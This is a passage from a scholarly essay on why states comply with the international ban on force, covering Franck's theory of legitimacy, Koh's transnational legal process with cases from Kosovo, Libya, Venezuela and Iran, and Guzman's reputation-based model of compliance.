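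The model's most useful contribution to preventing war may be information. Because of the ABM Treaty's rules on radars, neither side had to assume the worst about the other's plans. A government that uses preventive force is acting on a guess about what a rival will do later. Suppose it puts the chance that a rival will build and use a new weapon against it at 40 per cent, and expects to lose 100 if that happens. The expected loss from waiting is then 40. If a strike would remove the danger at a loss of 30, the government has reason to attack. If inspectors persuade it that the chance is only 10 per cent, the expected loss from waiting falls to 10, and it has reason to hold back, even if it cares nothing for the law and fears no punishment.

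Inspectors might also confirm the fear. If they raised the estimate to 90 per cent, the case for striking would be stronger. Transparency can therefore prevent wars based on mistaken fears but may hasten wars based on accurate ones. The same would be true of inspecting AI programmes, if that proved feasible. Poor information can also make an innocent act look like a violation and set off a spiral of retaliation. Downs recommends demanding more evidence before anyone retaliates. A government that expects a rival's next step to be decisive will find that advice hard to take, since gathering evidence uses up the time it has left to act.

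## Legitimacy: why some rules pull harder than others

The American international lawyer Thomas Franck opened *Legitimacy in the International System* (1988) by remarking that the surprising thing about international law is that nations ever obey it. States follow the rules even though there is little coercion behind them, and at times even against their short-term interest. Franck argued that a government feels pressure to obey a rule it regards as legitimate, and that the pressure grows with the rule's legitimacy. He called this pressure compliance pull, and expanded his explanation in *The Power of Legitimacy Among Nations* (1990).

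A rule is legitimate in this sense when people believe that states made it and apply it by "right process", meaning procedures that the community of states accepts. A government can therefore think a rule legitimate and still dislike what it requires. Chayes and Chayes treated an unclear text as a problem the parties could fix by talking, while Franck treated clarity as one of four properties that determine how strongly a rule pulls states toward compliance.

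### The four properties

Determinacy is how clear a rule's requirements are. Franck, in *Fairness in International Law and Institutions* (1995), illustrates it with two treaty definitions of the continental shelf, the seabed off a coast whose resources the coastal state may exploit. The 1958 treaty set the limit at a depth of 200 metres, or deeper where exploitation was possible, so the limit moved whenever drilling improved. The 1982 treaty is far more complicated, but it gives distances and depths that a surveyor can check. A government that wants to drill further out would find it much easier to justify doing so under the 1958 text.

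Franck's most striking evidence for determinacy is a legal defence that the United States chose not to use. In 1984 Nicaragua sued it in the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, over acts that included mining Nicaraguan harbours. The United States had accepted the Court's jurisdiction except in domestic matters, and had reserved the right to decide for itself which matters were domestic. Its lawyers could have ended the case by declaring the mining a domestic matter. Instead they raised objections that left the decision to the judges, and the United States lost, first on jurisdiction and then on the merits. Franck infers that the word "domestic" was too clear for any lawyer to apply it to another country's harbours without being laughed at.

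That is good evidence that a clear word limited what American lawyers would argue, but much weaker evidence that law limited what the United States did. It had already mined the harbours, and losing the case would matter little to it if it did not intend to obey the judgment. It withdrew from the case before the final judgment and then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

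Symbolic validation comes from the rituals, pedigree and age that mark a rule as an important part of the social order. UN peacekeepers carry light weapons or none, but Franck argues that their blue helmets and armbands inhibit far stronger armies, at least until the peacekeepers get drawn into the fighting. Old rules also gain authority because people fear that removing one may bring down others. After Iranian militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, neither the Court nor the Security Council would consider whether the embassy's past help to the Shah's secret police excused the seizure, because diplomatic immunity was too old and too central a rule.

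A rule has coherence if it treats like cases alike and bases any exception on a principle in general use. Franck imagines a plan to cancel the debts of poor countries whose names begin with the letters A to M. Nobody would think it legitimate, because no other rule distributes benefits by the alphabet. World trade rules forbid a country to favour some trading partners over others but allow special access for the poorest. That exception is coherent because it serves the purpose of expanding trade for everyone and because the UN makes a similar allowance when it sets members' dues.

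Adherence is a rule's connection to a hierarchy of rules about how states make, interpret and apply law. The rule that treaties are binding cannot rest on a treaty, or a state could escape all its treaties by leaving that one. Franck, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, concludes that such a rule binds states because they belong to a community of states. A rule whose authority derives from these fundamental rules should pull states toward compliance more strongly than a one-off bargain between two governments.

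In 1995 Franck added a second component, distributive justice, which concerns how a rule shares out benefits and burdens. A fair rule needs both legitimacy and justice, but the two can conflict, because legitimacy favours order while justice often requires change. In support, Franck cites the psychologist Tom Tyler's research on why Americans obey the law. Tyler distinguishes people who obey because they think a law is just from those who obey because they think the authority has the right to decide. The analogy with states is an assumption, since Tyler studied individuals dealing with their own authorities, not cabinets weighing an invasion.

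### Scoring the ban on force

The ban is determinate at its core, since no government can seriously doubt that it forbids sending an army to take a neighbour's province. It is unclear at two edges, imminence and small-scale force. The ban was once clear on imminence. Franck (2001), in *When, If Ever, May States Deploy Military Force*, recounts a discussion within the American delegation that helped draft the Charter in 1945. One member asked what the United States could do if a hostile fleet had set out for the Americas but not yet attacked. Harold Stassen, the delegation's deputy head, replied that the United States could not attack the fleet, but could send its own and be ready.

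Stassen's answer made some sense for ships, which take days to cross an ocean, but it could be suicidal against a nuclear missile, and governments have since reinterpreted the text. In his 1990 book, Franck called a clear rule that produces absurd results an "idiot rule". He called a rule with enough qualifications to avoid those results a "sophist rule", because the qualifications invite clever evasion. Article 51 began as something close to an idiot rule, and sixty years of argument over imminence have moved it towards a sophist one.

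The law on small-scale force is unclear because the ban applies to force, while the self-defence exception requires an armed attack. Zweifach (2013), in *Plugging the Gap*, calls the space between these thresholds a "force gap", in which a state may suffer violence and have no lawful military reply. Governments that dislike this result have a reason to call every small use of force an armed attack.

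The ban on the use of force has strong symbolic validation. It appears near the start of the UN Charter, and governments that use force almost always claim that an exception applies.

The ban on force has a mixed score on adherence. International lawyers widely regard its core as a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that states cannot override it by treaty. But the Charter provides no final judge of what the ban means. In 1945 Greece proposed giving that role to the International Court. According to Franck (2003), in *The Use of Force in International Law*, the proposal won 17 of 31 votes in committee, short of the two-thirds it needed. The Security Council and the General Assembly therefore do most of the interpreting, and their members are governments with interests of their own.

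Coherence is the ban's weakest point. The rule binds every state, but the veto shields the permanent members of the Security Council. The danger to everyone if the Council could order war against a nuclear power could justify part of this exception, but not vetoes of mild condemnation of a permanent member's friends. The General Assembly has no veto, but it has been inconsistent too. The UN was silent when Tanzania overthrew Idi Amin in Uganda. When Vietnam drove out the Khmer Rouge, who had killed a large part of Cambodia's people, the Assembly refused for ten years to accept the new government's credentials. Franck finds this inconsistency hard to defend as principled.

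The ban on force also falls short on distributive justice. Under the Charter, states agreed to give up force in return for collective protection, but Franck acknowledges that the UN has not kept this promise. A state with a dangerous neighbour has given up force and gets little protection, so it has grounds to think the rule unfair even if the drafters made it properly.

### Annexation, a strike and sabotage

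If Franck's criteria matter, the ban on force should restrain states more from some acts than from others. The scores below apply the criteria to three of these acts.

| | Annexing territory | Bombing a half-built weapon site | Covert sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determinacy | High: the act falls within the core of the ban | Medium: there is no armed attack, but governments stretch "imminent" | Low: states dispute whether it is force at all |
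| Symbolic validation | High: it changes borders and flags in public | Medium: the attacker has to claim self-defence | Low: nobody defends the act in public |
| Coherence | Medium: vetoes shield some annexers | Low: states that have the weapon deny it to others | Low: governments condemn it in rivals and practise it themselves |
| Adherence | High: peremptory norms protect a state's existence | Medium: the proper route runs through the Security Council | Low: no one reports it to the Council |
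| Expected pull | Strong | Moderate | Weak |

International reactions follow roughly this order. The UN never legitimized Indonesia's seizure of East Timor or Morocco's of the Western Sahara, and the Security Council authorized a war to reverse Iraq's seizure of Kuwait. One exception is India's conquest of Goa from Portugal in 1961, which Franck lists among the uses of force that the UN condoned, on the ground that it corrected a long-standing wrong. That case fits the later theory better than the original one, since many governments saw the end of a colony as just.

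Strikes on weapon sites have had a mixed reception. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of Osiraq in 1981, but few governments protested when Israel destroyed a reactor under construction in Syria in 2007. Israel did not publicly admit to the second strike until 2018, so for years other governments had no legal claim to reject. Sabotage has drawn the least reaction. The Stuxnet computer worm, discovered in 2010, wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither has acknowledged it, and the Security Council passed no resolution in response.

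This evidence has two weaknesses. It concerns how others reacted, while compliance pull is supposed to act on the government making the decision, and Indonesia and Morocco went ahead. A sceptic would also predict the same ranking. Annexation requires an army and a long occupation, an air strike takes a night, and sabotage may kill no one. States might avoid the most clearly illegal acts simply because those acts take the most troops, time and lives.

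Separating the explanations would require a case in which a government chose a more costly or less reliable method because it was easier to defend in law. A state that chose sabotage over an air strike for that reason would have changed its behaviour because of the rule, even though it still attacked its target. Secrecy alone does not prove such a motive. A government may hide sabotage because it expects condemnation, or only because it wants to avoid retaliation and use the method again.

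### Circularity, and whose belief counts

Franck's explanation risks being circular, because legitimacy can't explain obedience if the main sign of a rule's legitimacy is that states obey it. Some of Franck's properties avoid this problem. A reader can judge whether a rule's text is clear, or whether its exceptions follow a principle, without knowing how often states have broken it. Adherence is more open to the charge of circularity, since according to Franck the only evidence that the most basic rules exist is that "states habitually act in accordance with them" and courts give them effect.

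A researcher could avoid this circularity by asking people who do not know the compliance record to score a set of rules, then comparing the scores with what states did. Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret, because clarity might accompany obedience without causing it. States may write clear rules where they have little temptation to cheat and vague ones where they disagree. This is a version of the problem that Downs and colleagues found with shallow treaties.

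Another difficulty is deciding whose belief in a rule's legitimacy counts. It might be that of the president, the generals, the foreign ministry's lawyers, the voters or other governments, and Franck moves between the community's perception of a rule and the attitude of the state that has to follow it. The difference matters in a crisis. If a president thinks the ban legitimate, the restraint is close to what Koh calls obedience. If the president doesn't, but fears the disapproval of governments that do, the restraint lasts only as long as their disapproval seems likely to have serious consequences. A leader may also refuse to attack because of a moral self-image unrelated to the Charter.

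The Canadian international lawyers Jutta Brunnée and Stephen Toope offer a partial answer in their book *Legitimacy and Legality in International Law* (2010). In the chapter *Interactional law and compliance*, they argue that most research on compliance treats law as a simple fact, or as whatever states have formally consented to, and so overlooks the distinctive pull that Franck identified. In their account, legal obligation depends on three things. States must share an understanding of what the rule is for. The rule must meet standards that Brunnée and Toope take from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, including that it is general, public, clear, consistent and possible to obey, and that officials act as it requires. And states must keep applying the rule in a way that respects those standards. If they stop, the obligation fades even if the text of the rule hasn't changed.

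When a state invades its neighbour, Brunnée and Toope would therefore look for evidence in whether it offers legal reasons and whether others examine and reject them. The obligation may survive the invasion if others keep objecting on legal grounds, but it weakens if everybody stays silent. Because this test depends on more than obedience, it is less circular than Franck's. The question of whose belief counts also becomes less pressing, because a practice belongs to everyone who takes part in it rather than to any one person.

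Brunnée and Toope's account does not remove the sceptic's doubt. Goldsmith and Posner would call the legal reasons cheap talk, and Brunnée and Toope give no measure of how much practice is enough. Other states can also sustain an obligation by protesting after each violation without ever stopping one. The account explains how the ban survives a violation better than it predicts whether a determined government will commit the next one.

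### Kosovo and the plea in mitigation

If an obligation depends on how states respond to violations, forgiving one might damage it. Kosovo is the test case. In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop its forces from killing and expelling ethnic Albanians in the province of Kosovo. Yugoslavia had not attacked any NATO member. *The Kosovo Crisis*, by Franchini and Tzanakopoulos, describes the campaign as the first major intervention in Europe without Security Council authorization since the end of the Cold War revived the Council. Russia and China would probably have vetoed authorization. Two days into the bombing, the Council voted twelve to three against a draft resolution condemning it. In June, after Yugoslavia agreed to withdraw its forces, the Council set up a UN administration for the province.

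Franck pronounced Article 2(4) dead in a 1970 essay, but his *Recourse to Force* (2002) describes a Charter that has survived by adapting to circumstances its drafters did not foresee. Franck argues that some force may be unlawful and still deserve leniency. His chapter on this, *What, eat the cabin boy?*, alludes to an 1884 English case in which two shipwrecked sailors killed and ate a dying cabin boy. The court convicted them of murder and sentenced them to death. The Crown then reduced the sentence to six months in prison, and because this mercy came after the verdict, the law against murder remained as strict as before.

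In international affairs, governments take the place of a court, mainly in the Security Council and the General Assembly, and Franck calls them a jury. A state that pleads extreme necessity has to prove that the emergency was real, that it acted in good faith, that its means were proportionate and that its aims were reasonable. The plea can fail, as it did after the United States invaded Grenada in 1983. The United States could not show that its citizens were in real danger, and the UN condemned the invasion.

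Leniency may protect a rule better than a formal exception would. *Use of Force as a Plea of Necessity* compares two ways of helping emergency drivers who need to speed. The law could permit them to break the limit, or it could keep the limit and not prosecute them. Permission relaxes the rule and may encourage other drivers to speed, while under a policy of not prosecuting, everyone still knows that speeding is illegal. But strictness can also weaken respect for a rule. Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, asked whether a coalition ready to stop the genocide in Rwanda should have stood aside for lack of prompt Security Council approval. If the ban on force required that, many people would think less of it.

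But Franck does not separate leniency from exception. He writes that non-lawyers may be forgiven for seeing little difference between practice that modifies a treaty and practice that interprets it. If each pardon becomes a precedent for reading the Charter more loosely, together they create a new exception. The philosopher Thomas Pogge, in *Power v. Truth*, accuses Franck of trying to "subvert" the Charter's limits while its text remains unrevised. Henkin, in *Kosovo and the Law of Humanitarian Intervention* (1999), holds that intervention by states acting on their own authority "is and should remain unlawful", even for important humanitarian ends. Michael Reisman, another American international lawyer, replies in *Kosovo's Antinomies* that a precedent forbidding anyone to act effectively for the Kosovars might have been no better.

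The Kosovo jury was also far from independent. Franck counts the Council's refusal to condemn NATO as a sign of approval, but five of the twelve votes against the resolution came from NATO members, three of which could have vetoed it. Without those five votes, the result would have been seven to three, still in NATO's favour but by a much smaller margin.

Even an honest jury would wrongly excuse some governments. Suppose that 50 governments claim to be stopping a massacre and only 10 are telling the truth. A jury that judges four claims in five correctly would excuse 8 of the honest governments and 8 of the 40 dishonest ones. If its leniency then tempted more governments to invent a massacre, the jury would soon excuse more dishonest governments than honest ones. Franck recognizes this danger, so he cares less about refining the legal formula than about getting reliable facts to the Council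 quickly.

Events after Kosovo give some support to the fear of erosion. In 2017 the United States struck a Syrian airbase after a chemical attack on civilians. Schmitt and Ford's *Assessing US Justifications for Using Force* reports broad international support and few condemnations, although the situation lacked the prolonged, widespread suffering that usually precedes a humanitarian intervention. Just Security's *On the Principle of Non-Use of Force in Current International Law* (2019) criticizes two NATO members that carried out strikes in Syria for apparently feeling no real need to justify their use of force in law. Kosovo may not have caused this. But a plea in mitigation protects a rule only if the state that broke it admits to needing one, and other states cannot assess a government's legal reasons if it offers none.

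Franck's conditions would rule out most preventive force. A state that strikes first must show that it faced "an imminent and overwhelming attack" that would have crippled its ability to defend itself, and a half-built weapon cannot yet deliver such an attack. Early in 2003 Franck cited US Secretary of State Colin Powell's briefing to the Security Council on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as an example of how a government should present its evidence. The Council was not persuaded. The United States invaded anyway, and the weapons turned out not to exist.

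## Transnational legal process: how outside rules become a state's own

Franck's compliance pull acts on governments, but a rule also has to reach the people in them who plan and order an attack. Harold Koh's theory of transnational legal process describes how that can happen. Koh set it out in 1997, in a review of *The New Sovereignty* and Franck's book on fairness. He agreed with much in both books but thought they stopped too soon. Chayes and Chayes describe how governments argue with each other under a treaty, and Franck describes the qualities that make governments respect a rule. Neither book fully explains how the rule gets into a state's statutes, court decisions and office routines, so that officials follow it even when no other government is pressing them.

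### Interaction, interpretation, internalization

The process starts when somebody provokes an interaction, such as when a government protests, a campaign group sues, or a senator calls a hearing. The parties then have to interpret the rule by saying what it requires in the case before them. If the side that started the dispute succeeds, the state it challenged internalizes that interpretation, and the next dispute begins from there. Koh expects repeated rounds to move a state from grudging compliance towards obedience.

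A rule is internalized socially when the public accepts it so widely that most people follow it as a matter of course, politically when a country's leaders adopt it as policy, and legally when a statute, a judgment or an executive order makes it domestic law. Any of these forms can lead to another. Koh (2016), in *The War Powers and Humanitarian Intervention*, compares the result of internalization to the habit of wearing a seat belt.

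Koh calls those who drive the process "agents of internalization". Private campaigners put a rule on the agenda, sympathetic officials sponsor it inside government, and networks of experts carry arguments from one country to another. Courts and similar bodies declare what the rule means. Government lawyers then write procedures that require an agency to check its plans against the rule before acting.

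### A treaty rule in American hands

The ABM Treaty is a military example. Article V forbade the United States and the Soviet Union to develop or test space-based missile defences. In October 1985 the Reagan administration, which was planning such defences, announced a new interpretation that allowed both sides to develop and test systems using newer technologies, such as lasers. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, supplied the argument for it.

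The Soviet Union and several American allies objected, and so did Americans who had negotiated the treaty. Within days the Secretary of State, George Shultz, promised that the programme would keep to the old reading, although he maintained that the new one was justified. In the long dispute that followed, Chayes and Chayes attacked the new reading in the *Harvard Law Review*. Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, went through the negotiating record and concluded in 1987 that the Senate had approved the treaty on the old reading.

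The old reading of the ABM Treaty then became part of American law and politics, and American officials enforced it on each other although Moscow could not have enforced it on them. Congress refused to pay for tests that went beyond it. When the Senate approved the INF Treaty in 1988, it added a condition requiring the United States to interpret that treaty as the president and the Senate had both understood it at the time. In 1993 the Clinton administration formally returned to the old reading of the ABM Treaty.

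The case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the weapons were years away from a serious test in space, so the old reading barely restricted the programme. The Senate was also protecting its own power over treaties, which it might have done whatever the treaty's terms.

### Why force is harder

Nunn had two years, access to the record and a say over the budget. Opponents of an attack rarely have so much time, and American courts seldom help them. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 limits how long a president may keep forces in combat without Congress's approval, but federal courts have consistently dismissed suits under it without ruling on the merits, according to the Marquette Law School Faculty Blog (2011). When Representative Dennis Kucinich sued over the bombing of Libya, the court held that he had no standing.

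Secrecy prevents the interaction from starting. The Justice Department's opinion on the capture of Nicolás Maduro is dated 23 December 2025. American forces seized him on 3 January, and the public first saw a redacted text on 13 January, so nobody outside the government could have contested the reasoning before the raid.

That leaves the executive's own lawyers, the most important of whom work in the Office of Legal Counsel, a Justice Department unit whose advice the rest of the executive branch traditionally treats as binding. *Libya, "Hostilities," the Office of Legal Counsel* (Morrison 2011) argues that presidents benefit from this custom, because approval is more credible from an office that sometimes refuses it. Under George W. Bush, the office's head, Jack Goldsmith, who is better known in this field as a sceptic about international law, joined two senior colleagues in refusing to certify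 a secret surveillance programme. The White House gave way only when almost all of the department's leadership was ready to resign. Legal advice can therefore stop a president, but that dispute was about surveillance, not an attack on another state.

The lawyers' precedents on the use of force favour the president. Bradley and Galbraith (2016), in *Presidential War Powers as an Interactive Dynamic*, find that the US Constitution and the UN Charter each give a large role to a collective body, Congress or the Security Council, that often fails to act. In both cases the president then acts alone, and each episode becomes a precedent for the next. Presidents also use a strong case under one body of law to compensate for a weak case under the other.

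Bradley and Galbraith add that, after 1945, the United States came to read Article 51 in ways that matched the president's constitutional power to protect Americans abroad. Domestic law reshaped the American view of an international rule, which is the reverse of the process Koh's theory describes. Bradley and Galbraith do not claim to know how much any of these arguments changed what presidents did.

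### Libya and the meaning of "hostilities"

Koh became the State Department's legal adviser in 2009, and two years later he had to interpret a law on war himself. In March 2011 the Security Council authorized force to protect civilians in Libya from Muammar Gaddafi's army, and President Obama ordered air strikes without asking Congress. Because the Council had authorized force, the main difficulty was the War Powers Resolution rather than the ban on force. That law requires a president to withdraw American forces from "hostilities" after sixty days unless Congress approves, and the sixtieth day was 20 May.

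Goldsmith (2018), in *Executive Branch Crisis Lawyering and the "Best View"*, describes the debate inside the government, drawing on reporting by the journalist Charlie Savage. The Pentagon's top lawyer thought the administration would have a stronger legal position if it stopped the strikes and provided only refuelling and surveillance. The acting head of the Office of Legal Counsel and the senior lawyer at the National Security Council appeared to agree. Koh and Bob Bauer, the White House Counsel, argued instead that the bombing did not amount to "hostilities". Obama accepted their argument and the strikes continued. NATO ended the campaign in October, more than five months after the deadline.

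Koh (2011), defending the theory before a Senate committee in *Libya and War Powers*, pointed out that Congress had deliberately left "hostilities" undefined. In 1975 the executive branch had told Congress that it took the word to mean American units "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with enemy units. Koh then listed four limits on the Libyan operation: the United States had a supporting role in a NATO mission, its forces faced little danger, the risk of escalation was low, and its military means were modest. He said the conclusion might have been different if any of these had been absent.

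Critics thought the reading absurd. Morrison cites a report that, after NATO took command, American warplanes struck Libyan air defences about 60 times and drones fired missiles about 30 times. The drafting history was also a problem. According to a House report of 1973, Congress had chosen "hostilities" because it was somewhat broader than "armed conflict". Yet Koh (2011), in *Questions for the Record*, told the committee that American forces were in an armed conflict in Libya for the purposes of international law. Chesney (2011), in *Koh's Written Testimony on the WPR*, judged that Koh struggled with this point.

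Morrison worried more about how Obama reached the decision than about the legal interpretation itself. If the press reports were right, the president treated the Office of Legal Counsel's view as one opinion among several and picked the one that suited him. If a president does that often, the office's lawyers will start giving convenient answers. Eric Posner (Goldsmith's co-author on international law) and Adrian Vermeule saw nothing wrong with Obama's approach. They said the office's proper job was to supply the president with a legal "fig leaf" for important policies.

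Koh's defenders can reply that the law had shaped the operation long before May. Koh told the senators that the operation was "expressly designed to be limited". Obama ruled out ground troops from the start, and the United States handed command to NATO on 4 April. In its opinion of 1 April, the Office of Legal Counsel approved the operation partly because the expected "nature, scope, and duration" fell short of war in the constitutional sense, so the president knew that a much larger campaign would need Congress's approval.

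The dates give this defence some support. But with armies already in Iraq and Afghanistan, the president had plenty of other reasons to avoid a third ground war, and he rejected the one change his lawyers are known to have proposed in May. Law may well have influenced the design of the operation, but there is little sign that it influenced the decision to continue.

The reading also gave presidents an incentive to fight from a safe distance, because they could bomb for months if the clock started only when American troops were in danger. In *Bomb Away Mr. President*, Amar (2011) summarized the administration's position that American aircraft were dropping bombs, but nobody was firing back and no Americans were being killed. Koh denied that the theory was indifferent to the deaths of others, and argued that the Congress of 1973 had mainly wanted to prevent another Vietnam.

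Koh was a human rights official during the 1999 Kosovo bombing. He recalls that at the sixty-day mark, hardly anyone in the government doubted that the bombing amounted to hostilities. The Clinton administration kept going anyway and later relied on Congress's vote to fund the operation. In both cases the bombing continued past the deadline, and lawyers provided a legal justification.

Syria in 2013 is better evidence for Koh's theory. Obama was considering strikes over the use of chemical weapons and had no Security Council authorization. At the last minute he decided to ask Congress for approval. Bradley and Galbraith cite this as a case in which a president looked for support at home because his position in international law was weak. The delay gave Russia time to broker a deal on removing the weapons, and the United States did not strike that year. But the British Parliament had just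 voted against taking part, and American voters were tired of war, so law was at most one reason among several.

Bauer has since written, in Executive Functions' *Law and Process in the Iran Attack*, that arguing from executive precedent can be "a rigged game". Goldsmith adds that lawyers have always searched harder for a way to say yes when a president faces a grave threat. If so, internalized rules give way most easily when the temptation to attack is strongest.

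### Koh's prediction about Donald Trump

After leaving government, Koh applied the theory to Trump, who was openly hostile to international commitments, in *The Trump Administration and International Law* (2018). The book argues that Trump had achieved less than many people believed because he did not control the transnational legal process, in which officials, courts, cities, companies and foreign governments all took part. Rules that a state has internalized become routine and "sticky", and removing them takes sustained effort.

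The Paris climate agreement fitted the prediction for a while. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the agreement's own terms delayed the exit until November 2020, and his successor rejoined within months. *Trump vs. International Law* (Opinio Juris, 2018) accepts that the process "doesn't turn on a dime", but criticizes Koh for leaving out how the Obama administration had helped to create the problem by not always acknowledging and obeying the law on national security. *Review of Harold Hongju Koh, The Trump Administration and International Law* (Goldsmith, 2019) concludes that Koh overstated how far the process had checked Trump.

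The book also urged people to resist, and Murphy (2018), in *Trump vs. International Law*, called it an "unabashedly progressive manifesto". It is therefore not a neutral forecast of whether resistance will succeed. The theory itself is not tied to any political position. Koh, for example, wants the United States to internalize a rule that would narrow the ban on force by permitting some humanitarian interventions without Security Council approval.

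Monica Hakimi, another American international lawyer, accepts in *Why Should We Care About International Law?* (2020) that law can change what states do, but she finds Koh's reasons for valuing it thin. For example, Koh credits the UN system with a mission to end war, although international law permits some wars, including those fought with the consent of the state where they take place. Anyone who defends the law's results has to defend its permission of some wars as well as its ban on others. Hakimi thinks much of the law's value lies in committing governments to a shared way of arguing about public power, and she thought this practice was deteriorating under Trump. By that standard, a government does harm when it stops giving legal reasons, even if it otherwise acts as before.

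### The Charter in the opinions on Venezuela and Iran

The second Trump administration's published legal opinions can be used to check both Koh's and Hakimi's arguments. *Trump administration lawyers blessed US operation to remove Maduro from power* (AP, 2026) reported that the Office of Legal Counsel approved the Maduro raid on the grounds that it served important national interests and fell short of "war in the constitutional sense". Presidents of both parties had used that test. But according to Just Security, the memo set out the arguments and left the president to decide whether the raid passed. As of January 2026, the administration had not released its opinion on the 2025 strikes against boats.

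The memo "explicitly punts" on the Charter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump OLC's Punt on the Global Legal Case for Venezuela Matters* (2026). Bertrand and Cohen reported for CNN, in *Classified legal memo argues Trump wasn't constrained by US or international law*, that the full version found the president unconstrained by international law when he orders law enforcement operations abroad. According to a summary in Pompilio's *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela* (2026), the memo found the raid consistent with international law, which is hard to reconcile with the more detailed accounts. The memo also conceded that the raid would be an "armed conflict under international law", as quoted by the Church of the Brethren. Koh had made the same concession about Libya, but the Security Council had authorized the use of force there.

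The 2011 opinion on Libya listed supporting the Security Council's credibility as one of the national interests that justified using force. Fourteen years later, the same office approved an attack on a head of state's residence without deciding whether the UN Charter allowed it.

On 21 April 2026 the State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, published a fuller statement on the Iran war, an opinion defending it as lawful self-defence. The department put the opinion on its website but did not send it to the media, according to The Algemeiner's *US Legal Adviser Says Iran War Justified by Tehran's 'Aggression' Over Decades* (2026). Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* (2026) credits the administration for publishing its reasoning but calls the timing unusual. The opinion appeared 52 days after the war began and 13 days after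 a ceasefire paused it. In 2011 Koh publicly explained the legal basis for the Libyan strikes seven days after they started.

American officials thus still felt some need to justify the use of force under the Charter, at least over Iran. But a justification given after the fighting cannot have restrained it, unless officials had reasoned the same way in private beforehand.

### How fast a state can shed a rule

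The Venezuela memo built on the 1989 opinion, signed by William Barr as head of the Office of Legal Counsel, that the Charter does not bind the president in domestic law. Just Security's *Maduro Capture Operation and the President's Duty to Faithfully Execute U.N. Charter* notes that Congress and others had criticized the opinion for decades, and that the Justice Department had avoided relying on it in court. But nobody had withdrawn it. Because the United States had never fully internalized the ban on force, the administration had little to undo in domestic law.

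Even long-standing formal commitments can end quickly. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and it left in June 2002. The withdrawal made moot the interpretation of the treaty that Congress had defended for years. Kucinich and other members of Congress sued over the withdrawal, but a court dismissed that case too. Trump's second withdrawal from the Paris agreement took one year, while his first took more than three.

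In a crisis, a state can also override a rule it has deeply internalized. The American ban on torture was written into a treaty, a criminal statute and the army's own manuals. Less than eleven months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Office of Legal Counsel secretly defined torture so narrowly that many brutal methods fell outside it. Goldsmith withdrew the opinion in June 2004, the month in which the press published it, and Congress tightened the rules on interrogation the following year. The ban recovered once outsiders learned of the opinion, but too late to protect the prisoners, and a war started on a secret reading of the law would be even harder to undo.

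Public attachment to a rule appears to slow the process. Japan's 1947 constitution renounces war, and for decades Japanese governments held that the country could not fight in defence of an ally. In 2013 Prime Minister Shinzo Abe appointed a sympathetic diplomat to head the bureau that vets the government's legal positions. In July 2014 the cabinet reinterpreted the constitution to allow such force, but only when an attack on the ally threatens Japan's survival. Parliament passed the necessary laws in 2015 despite large protests. Abe never amended the text itself, which would have required two-thirds of each house and a referendum. Social internalization did not stop him from changing the rule, but it limited how far he could go.

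American domestic law might restrain a president more in a confrontation with a great power than it did over Libya or Venezuela. *War Powers and the Return of Major Power Conflict* finds that the test of "nature, scope, and duration" would probably be more restrictive in such a case, because a president could hardly describe the likely fighting as limited. Officials who opposed an attack could insist that Congress vote first. Much would depend on whether the president's lawyers expected retaliation, since a single strike on one facility looks small without it. The president could also call the strike self-defence, for which the executive branch claims authority to act without Congress.

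## Reputation, reciprocity and retaliation

A government that has never internalized the ban on force may still obey it if other states' reactions to a violation would leave it worse off. Guzman developed the best-known theory of how these reactions encourage compliance in a 2002 article, *A Compliance-Based Theory of International Law*, and a book, *How International Law Works* (2008). He shares Goldsmith and Posner's premise that states are selfish, but not their pessimism about law. He sorts the reactions into reciprocity, retaliation and reputation.

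### What a violation can cost

Reciprocity means that other states stop following a rule towards a state that has broken it. Two neighbours may each refrain from raiding across a ceasefire line. If one sends commandos across to kill a militia leader, the other may begin raids of its own because it has lost its reason for holding back, even if it has no wish to punish.

A state that retaliates, by contrast, accepts some harm to itself to hurt the violator or make it change course. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union banned most imports of Russian oil, although this risked raising its own members' energy bills.

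Reputation works through what other states expect the violator to do next. Finland had stayed out of NATO since the alliance began, but applied to join within three months of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, mainly for protection, because it now thought a Russian attack more likely. The invasion therefore led a state that Russia had not attacked to act against Russia's interests. A state also gives up nothing by revising its opinion of a violator, which is one reason Guzman relies so heavily on reputation.

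Reciprocity and retaliation do less than reputation to uphold the ban on force. A third country has no wish to answer the invasion of Ukraine by invading somebody itself, and Ukraine's right to fight back comes from the self-defence exception, not from reciprocity. Retaliation burdens the state that carries it out, so each state would prefer to leave it to others. Opinio Juris' *Reputational Capital and the International Criminal Court* (2008) notes that Guzman himself considers both tools weak in treaties with many members, and doubts that reputation does much better in some of them.

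Only part of the damage to an invader's reputation comes from breaking the law. Finland would have feared an invader next door even without the UN Charter. But Russia had promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders, when Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. Other governments learned from the invasion that Russia wanted Ukrainian land and that its promise had not stopped it. Guzman's theory concerns the second lesson, which makes future agreements with Russia worth less.

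### When a violation pays

In its simplest form, the theory compares a state's one-time gain from breaking the rule with its losses in later periods. Let G be the gain, after subtracting the losses and expense of the fighting. Let L be what the state loses in each later period because others trust it less, stop reciprocating or retaliate. The number d, between 0 and 1, measures how much weight the state gives to the next period compared with the present one. If d is 0.9 and each period is a year, a loss of 100 next year counts as 90 today, and the same loss a year later counts as 81.

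The losses then add up to Ld + Ld² + Ld³ and so on, a series whose sum is L·d/(1−d). The state complies if

G < L·d/(1−d).

With L = 2 and d = 0.9, the right-hand side is 18, so the state would turn down a gain of 17 but take a gain of 19. A loss of 2 a year can outweigh a much larger immediate gain because the state expects the loss to recur each year.

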